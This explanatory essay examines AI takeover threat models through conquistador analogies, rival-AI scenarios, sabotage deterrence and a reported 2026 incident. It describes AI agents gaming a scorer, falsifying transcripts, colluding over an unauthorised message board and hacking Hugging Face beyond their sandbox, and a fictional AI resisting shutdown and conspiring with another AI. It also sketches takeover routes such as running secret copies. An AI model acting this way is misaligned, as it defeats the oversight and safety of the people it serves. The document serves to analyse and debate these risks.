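In 2020 Kokotajlo, who later led the work on AI 2027, cited three European conquerors as evidence that a small force can sometimes take over a much larger society. He warned that he wasn't a historian and hadn't studied the cases in detail.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own capital, Tenochtitlan, and ruled through him for months. Its people rose against the Spaniards in 1520 and drove them out, inflicting heavy losses. Cortés returned the next year with a far larger army and captured the city. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro promised the Inca emperor Atahualpa peace, then seized him at their meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out to control trade in the Indian Ocean by taking its most important ports.

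| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own soldiers | about 500 at first | 168 | usually about 1,000 |
| Opponents | an empire of several million people | an empire larger than the Aztecs' | richer and more populous states, some with more cannons |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 by the final assault | some Inca generals | yes, and crucial |
| Disease | smallpox from 1520 | an epidemic before he arrived | no part |

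Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these results. He doesn't think 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He suspects the Europeans also had more experience of this kind of conquest. The Spanish had already taken the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa. Their opponents had never dealt with such visitors. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a textbook chapter, says Atahualpa had about 40,000 men nearby and felt he had little to fear.

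No AI would have experience of taking over a world. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might do instead, which is possible, but his three cases are no evidence for it. (Leela, for one, needed special practice before it could play well from behind.)

Historians give other explanations more weight than Kokotajlo does. Another Macmillan textbook says smallpox did as much as Spanish weapons and strategy to let Cortés take Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo answered readers who raised this by saying that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had fled the city, that it also killed his allies, and that Afonso succeeded without it. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because Cortés took the city after the epidemic. In Peru, disease had killed the previous emperor and helped to start a civil war between two of his sons. This may explain why Pizarro found a divided empire, but it doesn't explain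 how he captured Atahualpa, who had 40,000 soldiers nearby. They had survived the epidemic and still outnumbered Pizarro's men by more than 200 to one.

Local allies are a bigger problem for the comparison. The historian Matthew Restall stresses in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the Spaniards' native allies usually outnumbered them. In the final assault on Tenochtitlan, about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80 times as many local warriors fought an Aztec force about as large as the whole alliance. So Cortés joined a rebellion against the empire and helped to lead it, rather than defeating the empire with 500 men. He later betrayed his local allies.

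Kokotajlo draws much the same lesson. He suggests imagining a war between people who have AI advisers and people who don't, in which the advisers end up in charge of the winning side. If that comparison is right, an AI would depend on human divisions at least as much as on its own abilities.

The conquistadors had some failures, though Kokotajlo also says they had few to set against their successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the Spanish governor of Cuba had sent to arrest Cortés, later led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Mexico. Afonso failed to take Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513.

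An AI also differs greatly from a conquistador. People may be able to switch an AI off, an option the Aztecs didn't have with Cortés. Few conquerors now face a single opponent. One of Kokotajlo's readers asked why small, powerful groups don't take over countries today, and suggested that leading nations might punish them. The Aztecs couldn't call on anything like the coalition of more than thirty countries that drove Iraq out of Kuwait within seven months of its invasion in 1990.

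Atahualpa's capture might still be a useful precedent. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a later essay that uses the same case, argues that a small, clever system would only need to capture a few critical levers of power. Holding the Inca emperor was effective because his subjects obeyed him even as a prisoner. Most modern states would replace a captured president within hours, but many rely on the same few software companies, which might be harder to replace.

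### Rival AIs

The most hopeful argument about resisting a superintelligence is that it would not be the only one. If several companies and governments had systems of similar strength, a system that attacked people would have to deal with all the others, and its advantage over humans wouldn't help much against them.

Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that this objection is reasonable when the danger is one country or company with a powerful weapon, but not when AIs in general have goals that conflict with ours and are willing to cooperate. A rival company's AI would then work with the other AIs rather than against them, so he says what matters is the total strength of all the AIs compared with that of all the people.

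The conquest of Mexico shows that rivalry among the strong doesn't always protect the weak. Narváez brought a force about twice the size of Cortés's to stop him, but Cortés beat it in a surprise attack and recruited the survivors, which left him stronger. Kokotajlo finds it astonishing that the conquistadors won while fighting each other, and he expects AIs could do the same.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a story by Steven Veld, who worked on it with Kokotajlo and others. It changes two things about AI 2027: the leading American company has two competitors only a month behind it, and the company's hostile AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down.

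Agent-4 expects its owners to discover its goals, so it lets Chinese spies steal a copy of itself. The leading Chinese AI, which is also hostile to people, studies the copy and decides to work with it. Neither trusts the other, but each would lose to the United States if it acted alone. Later, Agent-4 spreads copies of itself around the world and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen accept. Like Cortés's allies, these governments accept help from a dangerous newcomer because they are more afraid of a power they already know.

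A third AI, Elara-3, is loyal to people. Veld thinks loyal and hostile AIs would each have advantages. A loyal AI would have human support, including most of the computers, and would find it easier to prove its loyalty because it would be telling the truth. A hostile AI could break laws and cause harm without asking anyone's permission. That would help it most in fields where attack is easier than defence, which might include biological weapons and hacking.

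Having more competitors therefore makes it more likely that at least one AI is loyal and also that at least one is hostile. Veld doesn't claim to know which effect would matter more.

In the story, the balance of power saves people's lives, but they lose most of the future. The hostile AIs think they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they offer to leave Earth alone in return for three-quarters of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 and the White House agree. This is far more than the hostile AIs' strength seems to justify. If each side cared only about its expected share and a war would do no damage, the hostile AIs should accept anything above 10%, and the humans should refuse to give up more than that. The settlement makes sense only because a war would kill huge numbers of people and the hostile AIs wouldn't mind, which lets them demand more in return for peace.

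The events seem a little too fast and too optimistic to Kokotajlo, though he says similar things often happen in the war games he runs. Like the story of Sable, this one can't establish what is likely, but it shows that the claim "other AIs would stop it" leaves open what those AIs would want and what they would settle for.

A balance of power also requires each side to know roughly how strong the others are. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that no predictable balance yet exists even between AI companies and the American government. The companies understand what they are building better than their regulators do, so a sudden advance could catch governments unprepared.

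### Threatening to sabotage the race

Governments could also try to keep anyone from building a superintelligence first, and in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose doing this with threats. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They say the only country with superintelligence might be as overwhelming to others as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs.

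Their idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, comes from nuclear strategy, in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. If one country races to build superintelligence, it might lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, or keep control, which would leave its rivals at its mercy. Either way, the rivals have good reason to sabotage the project, by quietly spoiling the AI's training or, in the extreme, by bombing the data centres. The first country doesn't try to build superintelligence because it expects this sabotage.

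Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position, because data centres are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they want governments to build data centres far from cities, let rivals see what goes on inside them and explain in advance how they would escalate.

A simple model shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Let *V* be what a country expects to gain if its attempt succeeds, *C* what it loses if rivals wreck the project, and *s* the probability that they do. The attempt is worth making unless

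*s* > *V* / (*V* + *C*)

If the gain and the loss are equal, a 50% chance of sabotage is enough to deter the country. If it thinks dominance is worth nine times what it could lose, the chance has to be over 90%. So the more powerful a country expects superintelligence to be, the harder it is to deter that country from building it. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that a frightened rival would also raise the loss, *C*, by threatening much more than the data centres.

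Veld's story points to another weakness, though it doesn't discuss their proposal. Threats work on those with something to lose, but his hostile AIs expect a stronger American system to make them irrelevant soon, and they value control of the universe so highly that they will accept a large risk of destruction. They want a war because it might cripple every country's defences at once, so a world in which governments stand ready to attack each other's computers would suit them. In the story, they spread anti-American propaganda, and Iran eventually attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

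Supporters of deterrence can fairly say that it is meant to work earlier, while governments still make the decisions and no such AI exists. But governments would then need to notice a dangerous project in time, and in Veld's story the Americans don't even notice that someone has stolen their best AI.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI models could hack. Its agents were supposed to work separately inside a closed environment, but many of them found ways to communicate, and some broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

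METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation and took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

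The investigators read the agents' written reasoning to find out why. The agents had worked out within hours how to get the answers, but they thought the automatic scorer would reject answers that obviously came from cheating. Their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. They weren't trying to escape, get rich or hurt anyone. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, but it seemed useful for what they were doing.

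Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, and announced it on 16 July. It had reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was responsible, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack. Scientific American reported that the damage disclosed at the time was limited.

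Those days of uncertainty matter for deterrence. If the agents had broken into a rival government's data centre, its officials might have blamed another country and retaliated before anyone learned the truth.

People who expect a superintelligence to find a way can point out that the agents' behaviour more or less fits their argument. The agents had a goal, the permitted ways of reaching it didn't work, and they found one that their owners hadn't planned for. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, gives an investigator's reasons for alarm. She had expected a few agents to have broken out separately, but found an organised effort. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, and several ended their runs early, to get information for the rest.

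Their cooperation is also new evidence about whether copies of an AI would act together. Before the incident, the best-known experiments showed models misbehaving alone. But the agents mostly came from a single internal model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. They also had similar aims and no reason to fight over the results. The incident therefore supports Karnofsky's reply about cooperating AIs more strongly for copies of one system than for AIs from rival companies.

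Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier to a full takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will be able to run copies of themselves secretly inside an AI company. They might then tamper with its security and its next models until they controlled the company. One of her readers listed ways an AI could take over, including nanotechnology and a robot coup, and doubted that most would be available so soon. But another reader pointed out that her six-month forecast covers only the secret copies. The later steps require much more, including governments and armies that rely on the company's AIs.

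Many sceptics see the escape as an ordinary engineering failure. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that very basic precautions would have prevented it. She thinks talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, the computer scientist John Thickstun makes a similar complaint about publicity. Looking back in October, Higgins (2026) says in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server.

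These criticisms are probably right about OpenAI's precautions, but they don't make the agents' behaviour less informative. Even if the security was weak, the agents still showed that they look for weaknesses to exploit. Karnofsky assumes that security holes are common, and this one was at a leading AI company that knew it was testing agents that could hack. The criticisms do count against the stronger claim that careful people couldn't have stopped these agents.

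The sceptics' best evidence is how the attack ended. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) notes that the agents kept running on OpenAI's own computers throughout. OpenAI could therefore still switch them off. Hugging Face also caught them without predicting their route, because it noticed an intruder on its systems. Believers say that one can expect a clever attacker to succeed without knowing its plan, but a defender can also sometimes detect an intruder regardless of how it got in.

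Thickstun argues that better AI can strengthen computer security as well as break it, so security depends largely on whether defenders have AI comparable to the attackers'. Defenders may have the better AI but be unable to use it when they need it. According to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to respond to the attack because safety restrictions stopped OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models from analysing it.

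### Would people heed a warning?

Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot". As far as anyone knows, the Inca emperor Atahualpa hadn't heard that Cortés had seized the Aztec emperor who let him into his capital. If he had, he might have kept Pizarro at a distance. People today, however, would hear about a failed takeover within hours and could prepare for better attempts.

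This works only if dangerous AIs make clumsy attempts first. Karnofsky expects a few such attempts, but he thinks AIs, like revolutionaries, would mostly wait until they had a real chance of winning. Cotra fears the July attack could be the last clear warning before it is too late, because later agents may hide better and companies may play down what they find.

The July agents made little effort to hide. They were trying to fool the scorer, and the investigators found that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but more than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the investigators saw were small, obvious tests, though Cotra says more extensive ones might have been harder to find. Greenblatt says agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before the attack.

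A period without incidents is therefore hard to interpret, because it is less reassuring the better AIs are at hiding. As an invented example, suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a new AI is hostile, and that a harmless AI never causes a false alarm. If a hostile AI would have a 90% chance of giving itself away within a year, a year without incidents should lower your estimate to about 9%. If it would have only a 10% chance, your estimate should fall only to about 47%.

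People must also respond to warnings. The Hindustan Times says hardly anyone cared about Hugging Face's disclosure of the attack until OpenAI's announcement five days later. In Veld's story, an AI knowingly leaves a dangerous flaw in hospital software, four patients die, and the public outcry makes the government act faster when evidence against Agent-4 appears. One reader thought this was far too hopeful. He guessed that changing policy that much would take about 10,000 deaths, and that the new policy would probably be bad.

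Before the attack, in April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran exercises to test how officials would respond if an AI company lost control of a system. It concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI could do. It has since proposed a scale of warning levels, from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a fundamental failure of control, which might at least help officials agree on how serious an incident is.

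In the week that OpenAI took responsibility, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful AIs to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. That would have been enough to stop the July agents, which never left OpenAI's computers. It would help much less against an AI like Agent-4, with copies in a dozen countries whose governments wanted to keep it running.
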